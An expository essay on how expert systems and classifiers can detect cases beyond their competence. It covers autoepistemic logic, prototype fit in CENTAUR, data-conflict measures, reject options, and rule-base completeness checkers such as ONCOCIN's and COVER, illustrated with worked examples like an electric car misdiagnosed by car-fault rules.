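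TEIRESIAS used a similar measure when it ranked MYCIN's topics partly by the number of rules, so the result is weak evidence against treating a count as a measure of expertise. The students judged fictional people, and Gentner and Collins suggest that the longer lists may have distracted them from what those people knew. The experiments also measured what people infer, not how often they are right, and Gentner and Collins cite earlier work in which people were systematically overconfident about their general knowledge.

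A rule-based program could apply the same inference to itself. It might infer that flooded engines are not a common cause of trouble because its rules don't mention them. But the mechanic forgot to mention them, so the conclusion would be wrong, and having many rules about other faults would only make the program more confident of it.

### A logic of the reasoner's own beliefs

Later logical accounts set aside how likely a store is to be complete and defined exactly what a reasoner with given premises does and does not believe. Moore (1985), in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, modelled an ideally rational agent that reasons about its own beliefs. His autoepistemic logic adds an operator L to ordinary logic, where Lp means that the agent believes p. ¬Lp means that it does not believe p, which is weaker than L¬p, the belief that p is false. If p is unknown, both ¬Lp and ¬L¬p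 hold.

Suppose the agent starts from a set of premises A. Its full set of beliefs, T, must contain exactly what follows by ordinary logic from three sources:

- the premises in A
- Lp, for every p in T
- ¬Lp, for every p not in T

A set that meets this condition is a stable expansion of A. T appears on both sides of the definition because the agent's beliefs include correct beliefs about what it believes.

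Take a car program with one premise, c, that the engine cranks. Let f mean that there is fuel in the tank. Neither f nor ¬f follows from c, so neither is in T, and the definition therefore puts ¬Lf and ¬L¬f into T. The program has derived that it does not know whether there is fuel. A further premise can make use of this:

(¬Lf ∧ ¬L¬f) → r,

where r means that the program should refer the case to a mechanic. T now contains r. If the owner then checks the gauge and adds f, T contains Lf instead of ¬Lf. The condition for referral no longer holds, and r disappears. In ordinary logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Logics in which it can are called nonmonotonic.

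Collins's inference can be written in the same notation. A standard example is a man's belief that he has no older brother. He has no direct evidence for it, but he believes he would know if he had one, which gives the premise b → Lb. He cannot derive b, so T contains ¬Lb, and ¬b follows. If he learns that he has an older brother, he adds b and withdraws ¬b. The logic makes explicit that the conclusion depends on b → Lb, but it provides no way to decide whether that premise is true, and it has no degrees of certainty for cases such as the Mekong. Adding a similar premise for every basic fact would have much the same effect as the closed-world assumption.

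If an agent's only premise is Lp → p (if it believes p, then p is true), it may consistently not believe p, but it may also believe p only because it believes it. If its only premise is ¬Lp → p, there is no stable expansion. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński argue in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* that Reiter's separate logic for default assumptions is a good logic for this kind of reasoning. It does not let a belief support itself.

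### "All I know"

Moore's definition assumes that A is the agent's only basis for its beliefs, but no sentence of the logic expresses this assumption. Levesque made it expressible in *All I Know*, an abridged report. The full article, *All I know* (1990), has an operator B for belief, like Moore's L, and a second operator O, where Op means that p is all the agent believes.

Listing the possible situations shows the difference. With c and f as before, there are four, because the engine either cranks or does not, and the tank either has fuel or does not. An agent believes whatever is true in every situation it has not ruled out. Bc requires only that the engine cranks in every remaining situation, so the agent might also believe f. Oc requires that the agent has ruled out exactly the situations in which the engine does not crank, which leaves one situation with fuel and one without. So Oc implies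 ¬Bf and ¬B¬f, while Bc implies neither.

When the owner adds f, the description of the program changes from Oc to O(c ∧ f), which implies Bf. Nobody has to withdraw a consequence of Oc, because Oc is no longer the premise. Levesque could therefore reproduce some nonmonotonic reasoning using only the ordinary notions of satisfiability, validity and implication.

Levesque also extended the account to statements about "some" and "all". Suppose that all a program believes is that the fuse or the relay has failed. The closed-world assumption produced a contradiction from this record. Here it follows that the program believes that some part has failed, and believes that it does not know which. In symbols, with F(x) for "x has failed":

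B ∃x (F(x) ∧ ¬BF(x)).

This is a more useful kind of ignorance than a blank, because it identifies what a mechanic should test next.

These logics describe ideal reasoners. In *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) object that the traditional view in the logic of knowledge gives agents every logical consequence of their information, which is not physically realisable. A real program may fail to find an answer that its premises imply, so it cannot infer from the failure that the premises leave the question open. This was less of a problem for a program with a small rule base, such as MYCIN, which could try every relevant rule. For richer languages there are also separate limits in principle.

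Even an ideal reasoner would misdiagnose the electric car. Suppose the program believes only the car rules, restated as plain if-then sentences without certainty factors, and the owner's four true answers. It then believes the starter battery is flat. If the language has a term for electric cars, it also follows that the program does not know whether this car is one. This correctly identifies the gap, but the program is equally ignorant of the car's colour and of anything else the rules leave out. Nothing in the rules makes the type of drive matter more than the colour, because the mechanic did not write down the condition that would have done so.

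## How can a program check that a case is of the kind it was built for?

The designers of a scope check decide beforehand which of the facts that the rules leave out are worth testing. Greene (1988), in *On Recognizing Ignorance*, surveyed knowledge engineers' methods for giving expert systems knowledge of their own limitations, and analysed them with computability theory. Greene wanted a system to recognise quickly that a problem was beyond its abilities and defer to another expert, perhaps a human. This seemed especially important in fields such as air traffic control and medicine, where expert systems might control processes on which lives depend.

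Screening questions require designers to foresee each problem, because each question detects only the problem it was written for. A test of fit requires less foresight, but it needs a good description of the cases the system can handle.

### Screening questions

A screening question sets a condition that the case must meet before the diagnosis starts. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, give the example of a program that monitors pregnancy from blood tests. Its model contains only the diseases relevant to pregnant women, so it does not cover a blood sample from a man. Asking whether the patient is pregnant would exclude that case, just as asking about the engine would exclude the electric car.

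Each question tests one assumption, and a rule base has many. The car rules also depend on the battery being in the car, the driver having the right key and no alarm having immobilised the engine. Asking about every assumption would make each session tedious, so the designers have to choose those that fail often enough, or do enough harm when they fail, to justify a question. The right choice can change over time. A mechanic in 1985 could reasonably have left out the question about electric cars, but the same rule base would need it today.

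The program can also accept the wrong case when the doctor answers its questions truthfully. If the laboratory has mixed up two samples, the doctor will correctly answer that the patient is pregnant and then enter a man's results. The program could detect this mistake only from the results.

### Values outside the expected range

The simplest check on the data compares each value with fixed limits. If someone leaves out a decimal point and enters a body temperature of 370 °C, the program can reject it without any medical reasoning.

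Rouse and Hammer list ten ways in which a system's models can fail to match the world in *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, a NASA report that also appeared as a journal article in 1991. Four concern the model itself, which may be incomplete, inaccurate, incorrect, or at the wrong level of detail for the available data. The other six concern its inputs and outputs, either of which may take unanticipated values, lack something relevant, or include something irrelevant. A range check on the data addresses only one of the ten, unanticipated input values.

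In their example of an incomplete model, an aircraft's landing gear is down and locked, but the circuit for the indicator light has failed. A program whose model leaves out that circuit will "confidently" conclude that the gear is not locked. A range check won't catch the error, because an unlit indicator is a normal input. A pilot may then follow the program's wrong advice, or the program may act on the error itself if it controls the aircraft.

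Rouse and Hammer also looked for such limits in the Pilot's Associate, a system that chose what to display to a fighter pilot. A retired military pilot with 5,000 flying hours watched a recorded mission in a simulator and pointed out displays that seemed wrong. This turned up 22 problems in 37 minutes. The most common type was a missing input, with six cases. For example, the system had no way to represent that the pilot needed the positions of cooperating aircraft. None of the problems was an input outside its expected range. The study had one pilot and one mission, so the proportions are not reliable, but they suggest that range checks would have caught few of this system's problems. Rouse and Hammer thought it was "not yet feasible" for an intelligent system to monitor itself during use.

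### Fit to a prototype

CENTAUR, a Stanford program for interpreting lung-function tests, compared the whole case with descriptions of typical patients. Janice Aikins designed it as an alternative to PUFF, which did the same job with MYCIN-style rules. In *A Representation Scheme Using Both Frames and Rules*, Aikins explains that each disease had a prototype with components such as total lung capacity. A component could have a range of plausible values and a measure of its importance, from 0 to 5. The expert could also list possible error values, which suggested a faulty measurement, and recommend a remedy such as repeating the test. Any value that was neither plausible nor a listed error was a surprise value, which the disease could not account for.

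In the printed session, a doctor has referred a patient with suspected asthma. Two of the first results suggest normal lungs, with certainties of 500 and 700 on a scale from −1000 to 1000. Two others suggest obstructive airways disease, in which narrowed airways slow the breath, with 900 each. CENTAUR then compares all the results so far with both prototypes. Five are surprise values for normal lungs, and each lowers the certainty of that prototype:

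| Surprise value for normal lungs | Result | Certainty of "normal" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Air left after breathing out fully | 261% of predicted | 700 |
| Total lung capacity | 139% of predicted | 400 |
| Share of the breath blown out in the first second | 40% | −166 |
| Flow in the middle of the breath | 12% of predicted | −499 |
| Slope of the flow curve | 9 | −699 |

These numbers match the arithmetic of certainty factors. The two results in favour of normal lungs combine to .5 + .7 × .5 = .85. When two certainty factors have opposite signs, the later version of MYCIN's formula divides their sum by 1 minus the smaller absolute value. If the first surprise counts as −.5, the result is (.85 − .5)/(1 − .5) = .7, as printed. The rest of the column follows if the next two surprises also count as −.5 and the last two as −.4. Obstructive airways disease gets .9 + .9 × .1 = .99, and CENTAUR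 then confirms severe obstruction with asthma as the subtype.

A rule base that used only the two normal results would have reported normal lungs at .85. The prototype prevented this by also checking other results that should have been normal. The car program had no such check. A mechanic describing a typical flat battery would probably mention dim dashboard lights. The electric car's lights are bright, so a flat-battery prototype would flag the mismatch even if the mechanic had never thought of electric cars.

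The check is less helpful if the program also has a prototype for a broken starter motor. A petrol car with that fault has bright lights but does not crank, and the same is true of the electric car. The program would therefore reject one wrong diagnosis but confirm another. Poor fit is a reason to refer a case only if no prototype fits, and the more prototypes a program has, the more likely one is to fit an unfamiliar case by accident.

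CENTAUR did not check whether a case belonged to its field. At the top of its network of prototypes was a general prototype for any consultation, and below it were prototypes for lung-function tests and for MYCIN's infectious diseases. The lung-function prototype would have been a natural place for a scope check, but it had no components. Its main purpose was to collect the initial data, and CENTAUR confirmed the prototype as soon as those data were collected.

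### Findings that the conclusion leaves unexplained

A diagnosis can fit every finding in its prototype and still leave other findings unexplained, so CENTAUR also tracked which findings it had explained. When it confirmed a prototype, it marked each fact whose value was plausible for that prototype as "accounted for". A total lung capacity of 126% of predicted, for instance, is plausible for obstructive airways disease but surprising for normal lungs. If some facts were still unaccounted for after CENTAUR had confirmed its diagnoses, it checked whether the patient might have more than one disease. If no prototype could account for a value, CENTAUR could report this, so that a technician could repeat the test or decide whether the case was worth pursuing.

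Aikins mentions another explanation, that a prototype's range of plausible values is too narrow, in which case the user could extend it to include the new value. This is a reasonable way to correct a prototype, but it could hide a case outside the program's competence. A patient with a lung disease for which CENTAUR had no prototype could produce the same unexplained value, and extending the range would remove the only sign that a prototype was missing.

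The check also needs findings beyond those the program requests to test its leading diagnosis. Suppose the electric car's dashboard shows a plug symbol. A mechanic would wonder what it meant, and no fault in the rule base explains it. But the owner cannot enter the symbol because no rule mentions it. If the program asked an open question about anything else unusual, the owner could report the symbol, and the program could refer the case even if it could not interpret the answer.

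### Violated assumptions in a causal model

By 1990 some expert systems used causal probabilistic networks, now usually called Bayesian networks, in place of rules. Such a network links causes to effects and stores the probability of each effect given its causes, so the program can calculate proper probabilities from any set of findings. The calculation still depends on background conditions that the network does not represent. Laskey (1991) points out in *Conflict and Surprise* that a medical program may confidently misdiagnose a patient whose disease is not in its network.

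Jensen and colleagues use Sherlock Holmes's burglar alarm to illustrate the problem. Burglars and earthquakes can both set it off, and both usually shake the house, so Holmes has installed a seismometer. Watson calls to report that the alarm is ringing, but the seismometer shows no vibration. The network calculates new probabilities for a burglary and an earthquake as usual, and these do not show that anything is odd.

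Jensen and colleagues therefore proposed a separate measure of conflict between findings x, …, y:

conf(x, …, y) = log₂ [P(x) × … × P(y) / P(x, …, y)].

The numerator is the probability the findings would have if they were unrelated, and the denominator is their joint probability under the network. Findings with a common cause should usually occur together more often than unrelated ones, which makes the measure negative. For the alarm and the still seismometer, the measure is 4.5, so the combination is about 23 times less likely under the network than if the two were unrelated.

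They tested the measure on part of MUNIN, a network for diagnosing muscle and nerve diseases. They asked its builder for a complete set of normal findings for one muscle, and were surprised to get a conflict of 23.3. By having the program calculate conflict separately for groups of findings, they traced the problem to one measurement, which the builder had given as 200 microvolts instead of 540. The network had accepted 200 because it was a legal value, suspicious only in combination with the other findings. After the correction, the total conflict fell to −1.5.

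This was an error in the data, but Jensen and colleagues argue that the model cannot distinguish such an error from a patient outside MUNIN's field. It also has to distinguish both from a rare case that it does cover. Suppose the network includes floods, which can set off the alarm and have a prior probability of .001. The alarm and the still seismometer make a flood about 49 times more likely, raising its probability to about .05. This increase is larger than the factor of 23 by which the findings conflict, so a flood can explain the conflict. Holmes then sees heavy rain outside, which raises the probability of a flood to .84. If no cause in the network passes this test, there is more reason to suspect the data or the network.

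A small positive conflict value is weak evidence against the model. Laskey constructed an example in which conflict is positive 55% of the time even though the model is correct, but also proved that very large values are improbable under a correct model. The measure would not help with the electric car, because the owner's four answers do not conflict with one another.

### A posterior of .99 from two poor explanations

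A simple calculation shows why a probabilistic diagnosis can hide a poor fit. Suppose a program covers diseases A and B and assumes that every patient has exactly one of them. They are equally common, and a patient's findings have a probability of .0001 under A and .000001 under B. The posterior probability of A, meaning its probability given the findings, is

(.5 × .0001) / (.5 × .0001 + .5 × .000001) = .00005 / .0000505 ≈ .99.

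The .99 reflects only that the findings are 100 times more probable under A than under B. If the probabilities were .1 and .001, the posterior would be the same. The warning sign is the low overall probability of the findings, which is about .00005 in the first case compared with .05 in the second. Calculating the posterior involves dividing by this probability, so the result no longer shows how low it was.

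One method for deciding when to withhold an answer uses only the posterior probabilities of the classes. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimal rule for programs that sort patterns into classes. The program rejects a case if 1 minus the highest posterior exceeds a threshold t. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, shows that the best t is the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. An answer with posterior p is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is 1 − p times the loss from an error. Rejection is better when that exceeds the loss from a rejection.

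If an error is 20 times as bad as a referral, t is .05. For the patient above, 1 − .99 is .01, which is below t, so the program diagnoses A. It would refer the patient only if an error were more than about 100 times as bad as a referral.

This is the right decision if the patient certainly has A or B. Chow assumed that all the classes and their probabilities were known. Laskey analysed what happens when that assumption can fail. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has neither disease and that the findings have a probability of .1 in such patients. The weight for "neither" is .001 × .1 = .0001, compared with .999 × .0000505 ≈ .00005 for A and B together. The probability that the patient has neither disease is therefore about two in three, and the probability of A falls from .99 to about .33.

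But nobody has the figure of .1. The designers left out the other diseases to avoid having to model them, so the program cannot calculate how well an unknown disease would explain the findings. It can still calculate how well its known diseases explain them, and treat a poor fit as a warning.

Even then, a low probability means little by itself. Suppose a program uses 14 independent tests, each as likely to be positive as negative. Every possible set of results has a probability of about .00006, so an ordinary patient would score almost as low as the one above. Laskey concludes that the program must compare the probability of the findings with the probabilities of other possible findings.

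Jensen and colleagues describe a way to do this that J. D. F. Habbema proposed in 1976. The program adds up the probabilities of all combinations of findings that are no more likely than the one it observed, and treats the case as surprising if the total is below a threshold between 1% and 10%. With the 14 tests, every combination is equally likely, so the total is 100% and the program gives no warning. For Holmes's alarm and still seismometer, the total is 3%. But 14 yes-or-no tests have 16,384 combinations and 50 have about 10¹⁵, so Jensen and colleagues considered the method impractical in general. Their own measure needs only the probabilities of the observed findings.

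### Rejection for ambiguity and by distance

Chow's rule rejects a case when two or more known classes are plausible. If classes A and B each had a posterior probability of .5, the rule would refer the patient at any threshold below .5. Bernard Dubuisson and Mylène Masson called this ambiguity rejection in 1993. They added distance rejection, for cases too far from any known example to belong to a known class.

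A program may need both, for example if it classifies new patients by comparing them with past ones. Suppose the ten most similar past patients all had disease A. A common estimate of the posterior is the share of these neighbours with each disease, which gives 1 for A. The estimate is the same whether the neighbours are almost identical to the new patient or very different. Dubuisson and Masson's test uses the average distance to the neighbours, so it can reject the patient when they are very different. Someone still has to choose the maximum distance to accept.

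Adding "unknown" as another class and applying Chow's rule does not work, Dalitz explains, because the distribution of unknown cases is itself unknown and no training examples can supply it. MUNIN's builders had tried something similar by adding "other" states to their network. They had to assign probabilities to findings under "other" without specifying what "other" was. According to Jensen and colleagues, the builders fed the network conflicting data and adjusted the probabilities until "other" came up when it should.

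*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes several points at which a program can decide to reject a case. A separate filter can examine the case before the main program does, but it typically detects only novelty, because it has no access to the main program's answer or to any sign that the case was ambiguous for that program. A check that runs afterwards can use the program's confidence in its answer, but then depends on how good that confidence measure is.

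Neither kind of rejection detects the electric car, because the owner's four answers are also typical of a petrol car with a flat battery. A distance test can work only if the program records something that differs between the two cars, such as the dashboard lights.

### Unfamiliar inputs in learned systems

Systems that learn from examples have the same problem when an input differs in kind from their training data. *Classification with Reject Option*, a 2025 paper on such systems, still presents Chow's rule as optimal and distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. However, many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs rely on a model trained only to tell known classes apart.

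Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a basic mistake. Some of these methods treat an uncertain answer as a sign of an unfamiliar input, but a familiar input can be ambiguous, and a model can give a confident answer to an unfamiliar one. Others measure distance in the features the model has learned, but a distant input is not necessarily unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that both approaches make errors that larger models and more training data do not remove, and that training on examples of unusual inputs did not solve the problem either. They also found fundamental limitations in models that estimate the probability of the input itself, which is much like the overall probability of a patient's findings.

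Training a model to distinguish known classes does little to preserve information that does not help with that task. If an unfamiliar input differs from familiar ones only in information the model has discarded, the model will treat it as familiar, as the car program did with the electric car.

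## Could gaps in a rule base be found before it was used?

A scope check runs on each new case, but developers can also look for gaps in advance by examining the rules. Davis had seen no easy way to do this. In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982) found a way by assuming that there should be a rule for every combination of the conditions that the existing rules use. Their program listed the combinations without a rule and left an expert to decide which of them mattered.

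### The rule checker for ONCOCIN

The program checked the rules of ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in trials of experimental treatments. ONCOCIN's rules determined, for example, the dose of each drug at each visit. Two features made them easier to check than MYCIN's. ONCOCIN treated every value as certain, so a condition either held or did not. Each rule also specified the context in which it applied, such as one drug within a particular combination.

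The checker worked as follows:

1. It grouped the rules by conclusion and context. One group, for example, contained every rule that set the dose of the drug Cytoxan in a combination called CVP.
2. It found all the attributes that the conditions in the group mentioned.
3. It made a table of every combination of values of those attributes, with the rules that would succeed for each combination and what they would conclude.
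4. It searched the table for conflict (two rules succeed together but conclude different things), redundancy (two rules succeed together and conclude the same thing), subsumption (two rules conclude the same thing, but one has extra conditions) and missing rules (no rule succeeds).

In the printed example, someone has added one rule, deleted another, and asked for the table for Cytoxan. The group has seven rules and three attributes. Rule 76 is a default, which ONCOCIN tries only if the ordinary rules fail.

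| Do the blood counts call for a lower dose? | First cycle of treatment? | First cycle after radiation? | Rules that succeed | Problem reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 80 (76 as default) | |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 667, 67 | Redundancy |
| No | Yes | No | 76 as default | |
| Yes | Yes | No | none | Missing rule |
| No | No | Yes | 82 (76 as default) | |
| Yes | No | Yes | 600, 69 | Conflict |
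| No | No | No | 76 as default | |
| Yes | No | No | none | Missing rule |

Because of the conflict, a patient's dose could have depended on which of the two rules ONCOCIN tried first. Rule 69 lowers the dose because of the blood counts, rule 600 does not, and ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that succeeded. Both missing rules also concern patients whose blood counts call for a lower dose. For each missing rule, the checker could print a draft with the conditions filled in and the dose left blank for the expert.

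Conflict is the only one of the four problems that is certain to be an error. Redundancy does little harm in ONCOCIN until someone changes one of the two rules and forgets the other, but in a system with certainty factors it causes the same evidence to be counted twice. A rule may be missing because its combination of conditions cannot occur. The 1984 version of the paper, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, gives the examples of pregnant males and alcoholic infants. Suwa and colleagues planned to record such impossible combinations so that later tables could leave them out.

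The team ran the checker repeatedly while writing ONCOCIN's rules. Suwa and colleagues report that it suggested rules the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicting and redundant rules. These usually arose because someone had given a rule the wrong context and so put it in the wrong table. Once it proposed a rule for a meaningless combination. While discussing why it was meaningless, the team realised that several yes-or-no attributes were really different values of a single attribute. The specialists and programmers found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules. Suwa and colleagues give no counts, so it is hard to judge how often a reported gap was real.

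A default can also hide a gap. Another printed table sets the dose of the drug DTIC, as a percentage of the normal dose, for patients with few white blood cells. One rule gives 25% for counts from 1,500 up to 2,000, another gives 50% for the next range up, and the default is 100%. The checker found no problems. But neither rule covers counts below 1,500, so on this table alone the patients with the fewest white cells would get the full dose. ONCOCIN may well have handled these patients elsewhere, for example by postponing treatment. Either way, the checker could not have flagged the missing range, because the default filled every empty row.

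### A table of 24 combinations

The car program can show the method on a complete set of rules. Suppose the mechanic rewrites the rules without certainty factors, using three attributes: whether the engine cranks (two values), the smell of petrol (none, faint or strong) and the position of the gear selector (park, reverse, neutral or drive). There are 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 combinations, and four rules cover 20 of them:

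| Engine | Smell of petrol | Gear selector | Conclusion | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not crank | Any | Park or neutral | Fault in the starting circuit | 6 |
| Does not crank | Any | Reverse or drive | Selector in the wrong position | 6 |
| Cranks | None | Any | No fuel reaching the engine | 4 |
| Cranks | Faint | Any | Weak spark | 4 |
| Cranks | Strong | Any | No rule | 4 |

The checker lists the last four combinations. The mechanic can dismiss two of them, because an automatic car normally will not crank in reverse or drive. The other two describe a flooded engine, which the mechanic forgot to cover in the original rule base. The checker finds this gap without any information about engines, before a driver encounters it.

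### Growth of the tables

Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations, so thirty attributes give 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. Even if the rules covered 99.9% of these, more than a million gaps would remain, far too many for an expert to judge.

ONCOCIN avoided this because its contexts divided the rules into small groups. Many rule bases do not divide so well. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, mention two of their own, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90% of the rules drew conclusions about the same attribute. Grouping by conclusion would leave nearly all of those rules in one table.

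Their tool COVER, developed at Concordia University in Montreal, used two shortcuts. It combined only attributes that the existing rules already connected, for instance by using them in the same rule. It also tested small combinations before large ones, and when it found an uncovered combination it skipped every larger one that contained it. The second shortcut makes the list shorter as well as quicker to produce. For example, the two missing rules for Cytoxan amount to one gap, which occurs when the blood counts call for a lower dose and it is not the first cycle after radiation, whether or not it is the first cycle of treatment.

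For a rule base with 144 rules and 49 attributes, each with three possible values, a full table would have 3⁴⁹ combinations, or about 2.4 × 10²³, while COVER generated about 11,000.

COVER could also follow chains of rules, which the ONCOCIN checker did not. Suppose one rule calls for a tow truck if the engine does not crank, a second infers a fuel fault if it does crank, and a third calls for a tow truck if there is a fuel fault. A table of the towing rules has an empty row for a car that cranks and has no fuel fault. The ONCOCIN checker would report that row as a gap, but COVER would identify it as harmless because the second rule makes the combination impossible.

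### Results on real rule bases

Preece and Shinghal (1994), in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, ran COVER on five rule bases from organisations including NASA, Bell Canada and the UK health service. The developers had already tested all five by other means and delivered them to users. COVER still found errors, which the developers then corrected.

Warnings about gaps were among the less reliable ones. Developers had often left out a rule on purpose, because the program was supposed to do nothing in that case. Other warnings concerned cases that could not arise in practice. In DMS1, Bell Canada's program for diagnosing faults, COVER reported a missing rule for the case in which the user had replaced a fuse that had not blown. A user who finds the fuse intact has no reason to replace it, but COVER had no means of ruling the case out.

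Preece's *Building the Right System Right* (1998) summarises the results for four of the systems, listing 16 gaps in TAPES, which recommended products for a maker of adhesive tape, and 17 in DISPLAN, a health-care planning system. It lists none for DMS1, although COVER had reported at least the one about the fuse, so the figures probably include only gaps that turned out to be errors. If so, TAPES and DISPLAN contained 33 real gaps between them after passing their developers' tests.

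Experiments with planted faults give some idea of how much such tools miss, though not all the faults were gaps. *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* (Preece, 2001) describes an experiment on two systems for the nuclear power industry. Groups with a checking tool found almost twice as many faults as groups who read the rules without one, and those with an enhanced version of COVER found 59%. In another experiment, researchers planted faults in three copies of a 207-rule program for diagnosing aerospace equipment. A tool that looked only for missing knowledge found at least 27% of the faults in each copy. Adding a tool for conflicts and redundancy and another that generated test cases raised this to at least 61%. Preece considered the overall evidence sparse, since each study used different tools on different systems.

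The most ambitious of these projects, EVA, left no such results. Lockheed worked on it from 1986 to 1993 and meant it to check any expert system in any language. Developers could add metaknowledge that the rules left out, such as that "male" and "pregnant" are incompatible, and EVA then searched for inputs from which the rules would derive both. Its check for gaps was much weaker. The published descriptions mention only missing values, as when there are rules for small and large items but none for medium ones. Preece and colleagues found only toy examples in the papers on EVA, and according to Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1994), nobody inside or outside Lockheed was using it by then.

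### Terms that no rule mentions

The electric car matches one of the 24 combinations in the table. Its engine does not crank, there is no smell of petrol, and the selector is in park or neutral. A rule covers that combination, so the checker reports no gap. The table has no column for the type of drive because the checker builds its columns from the attributes in the rules.

Preece calls this a fundamental limitation of all such programs, because they can inspect only the form of the existing rules and have no knowledge of the real world. COVER's first shortcut narrows the search further. If the developers never connected two attributes, COVER may not test them together, even though both are in the rule base.

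One of COVER's simpler checks comes a little closer to the problem by reporting any input that the developers declared but no rule uses. COVER would have reported the type of drive if someone had put it on the owner's questionnaire and the mechanic had then ignored it, but not if nobody had thought to ask about it.

The method becomes useful again once the missing term appears in a rule. Suppose the mechanic adds "the car has a combustion engine" to the rule about the starting circuit. The table now has 48 combinations, half of them for cars without a combustion engine. Six of the new gaps are for such a car that does not crank in park or neutral, as is the case with the electric car. A mechanic who had added the condition only to be precise would now have to consider what else might stop an electric car.

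In *Use of Metaknowledge in the Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a report for NASA, Morell (1989) separates these failures. Morell calls a system complete for a set of problems if it can express each one, derive a result, and get a result that solves the problem. It can be incomplete because its language cannot express the problem, because its knowledge base lacks something, or because its inference engine is too weak. The flooded engine is missing from the knowledge base, while the electric car cannot be expressed in the system's language. Verifying that the language is adequate would require a formal description of the whole field, and Morell asks how anyone could characterise all the potential faults in an aircraft engine.

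Morell also proposed that developers routinely record metaknowledge about each piece of knowledge, including its source, its reliability, the limits of its applicability and how long it should stay in the system. A review date on rule 1 of the car rules, for example, might have prompted someone to recheck it after electric cars became common. The report contains no experiment, and Morell called for a trial of the verification techniques on a real system.

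### Developers and the running program

The ONCOCIN checker, EVA and COVER all reported their findings to the people who built or maintained the rules. In the published accounts, nobody gave the list of gaps to the running program so that it could check whether a case was within its scope. The list would usually have added little, because when a case falls in an empty row, no rule succeeds, and the program can detect that itself, as it could with the flooded engine. A list might have helped where one rule depends on another's failure to reach a conclusion, as when Davis deleted a rule from MYCIN. A note that the organism's category was unknown because of a gap in the rules could have stopped the program from treating the unknown category as evidence.

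Morell suggested a different use of verification results at run time. In safety analysis, developers specify outputs that must never occur and trace which states of the program could lead to them. Even if there are too many states to check them all, the developers can identify some as safe. The inference engine could store that set as metaknowledge and treat conclusions from any other state as less reliable. Morell did not build this, and it would have the same limitation as the checkers, because the program describes its states in the terms of its rules.

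## What did it take to build a module that judges competence?

The ONCOCIN checker and COVER reported their findings to developers. Around 1990, a European research project called REFLECT tried to judge a program's competence while it was running, by adding a second program that examined each new problem and the first program's means of solving it. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, REFLECT aimed to lay the foundations for expert systems "knowledgeable of the limits of their competence". Its partners were the University of Amsterdam, the German computer science institute GMD, the Netherlands Energy Research Foundation and the firm BSR-Consulting.

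Keravnou and Washbrook (1989), in *What is a deep expert system?*, had recently described one such limit. Human experts can refer clients whose cases fall outside their expertise, but the expert systems of the time could not recognise such cases. For example, a program for managing breast cancer might be monitoring a patient who is responding well to radiotherapy but then develops lung cancer. The program needs to notice this quickly so that a second program, for lung cancer, can help manage the patient. Keravnou and Washbrook call the knowledge needed to do this "peripheral knowledge". Merging the two programs would not remove the need for it, because each part would still have to recognise when to involve the other.

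### OFFICE-PLAN

REFLECT did much of its work on a different kind of limit. Its main test system, GMD's OFFICE-PLAN, assigned the employees of a research institute to rooms. Karbach and Voß list the requirements in *MODEL-K for prototyping and strategic reasoning at the knowledge level*. For example, the head of the group and the secretary should be next door to each other, and smokers should not share with non-smokers. Each room should have enough space and computers for its occupants, and nobody should have more room-mates than they can tolerate.

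OFFICE-PLAN first matched these general requirements with particular people. If Monika smoked and Uli did not, the requirement about smoking became the constraint that Monika and Uli must have different rooms. The program then searched for all assignments that satisfied the constraints and filtered them by room requirements such as size.

Often no assignment satisfies everything. Voß, Karbach and colleagues (1990) argue that problems of this type usually have too many requirements, so the real skill lies in finding the right compromises. A competent system should therefore assess a problem before trying to solve it. They proposed an architecture with separate modules for several parts of that assessment, including:

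- feasibility tests, to find parts of the problem that have no solution
- cost assessment, to estimate how much work a solution will take
- assessment of missing or unreliable knowledge
- relaxation, to propose changes to the requirements when the problem has no solution

Many of the modules relied on abstraction, which here means replacing the problem with a simpler one. The system could drop a requirement, weaken its conditions, or change the world the problem describes.

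### A floor that is too small

In an invented example, a group has three rooms, of 10, 16 and 20 square metres. Its head needs 18 square metres and each of its four researchers needs 8. One researcher is the group's only smoker.

The smoker must have a room alone, which leaves two rooms for the other four people. There are 3 × 2⁴ = 48 assignments that satisfy this constraint. If OFFICE-PLAN generated them all and then checked room sizes, it would reject every one.

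A feasibility test can reach the same result with one comparison. It drops the requirement about smoking and replaces the three rooms with a single room of 10 + 16 + 20 = 46 square metres. The five people need 18 + 4 × 8 = 50, so they do not fit. This settles the original problem too. In any valid assignment, the people in each room need no more space than the room has:

sum of needs in room r ≤ size of room r.

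Adding these inequalities over all the rooms gives

sum of all needs ≤ total size of all rooms.

Since 50 is greater than 46, no valid assignment exists. The argument works because every solution to the original problem would also solve the simpler one. If the abstraction made the problem harder in some respect, the abstract version could have no solution even when the original had one.

The saving is trivial here, but the number of possible assignments grows quickly. With 25 people and 13 rooms, there are 13²⁵, or about 7 × 10²⁷, before any constraints apply. OFFICE-PLAN's constraint solver did not have to try them one by one, but comparing the totals would still take only a few dozen additions.

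Passing the test does not guarantee a solution. Suppose the relaxation module proposes giving the head 14 square metres, which brings the total down to exactly 46. The smallest room can take one researcher. Whether the head takes the middle room or the largest, the other can take two researchers, so one researcher has no room. The test misses this because it adds up leftover space in different rooms as if it were in one place.

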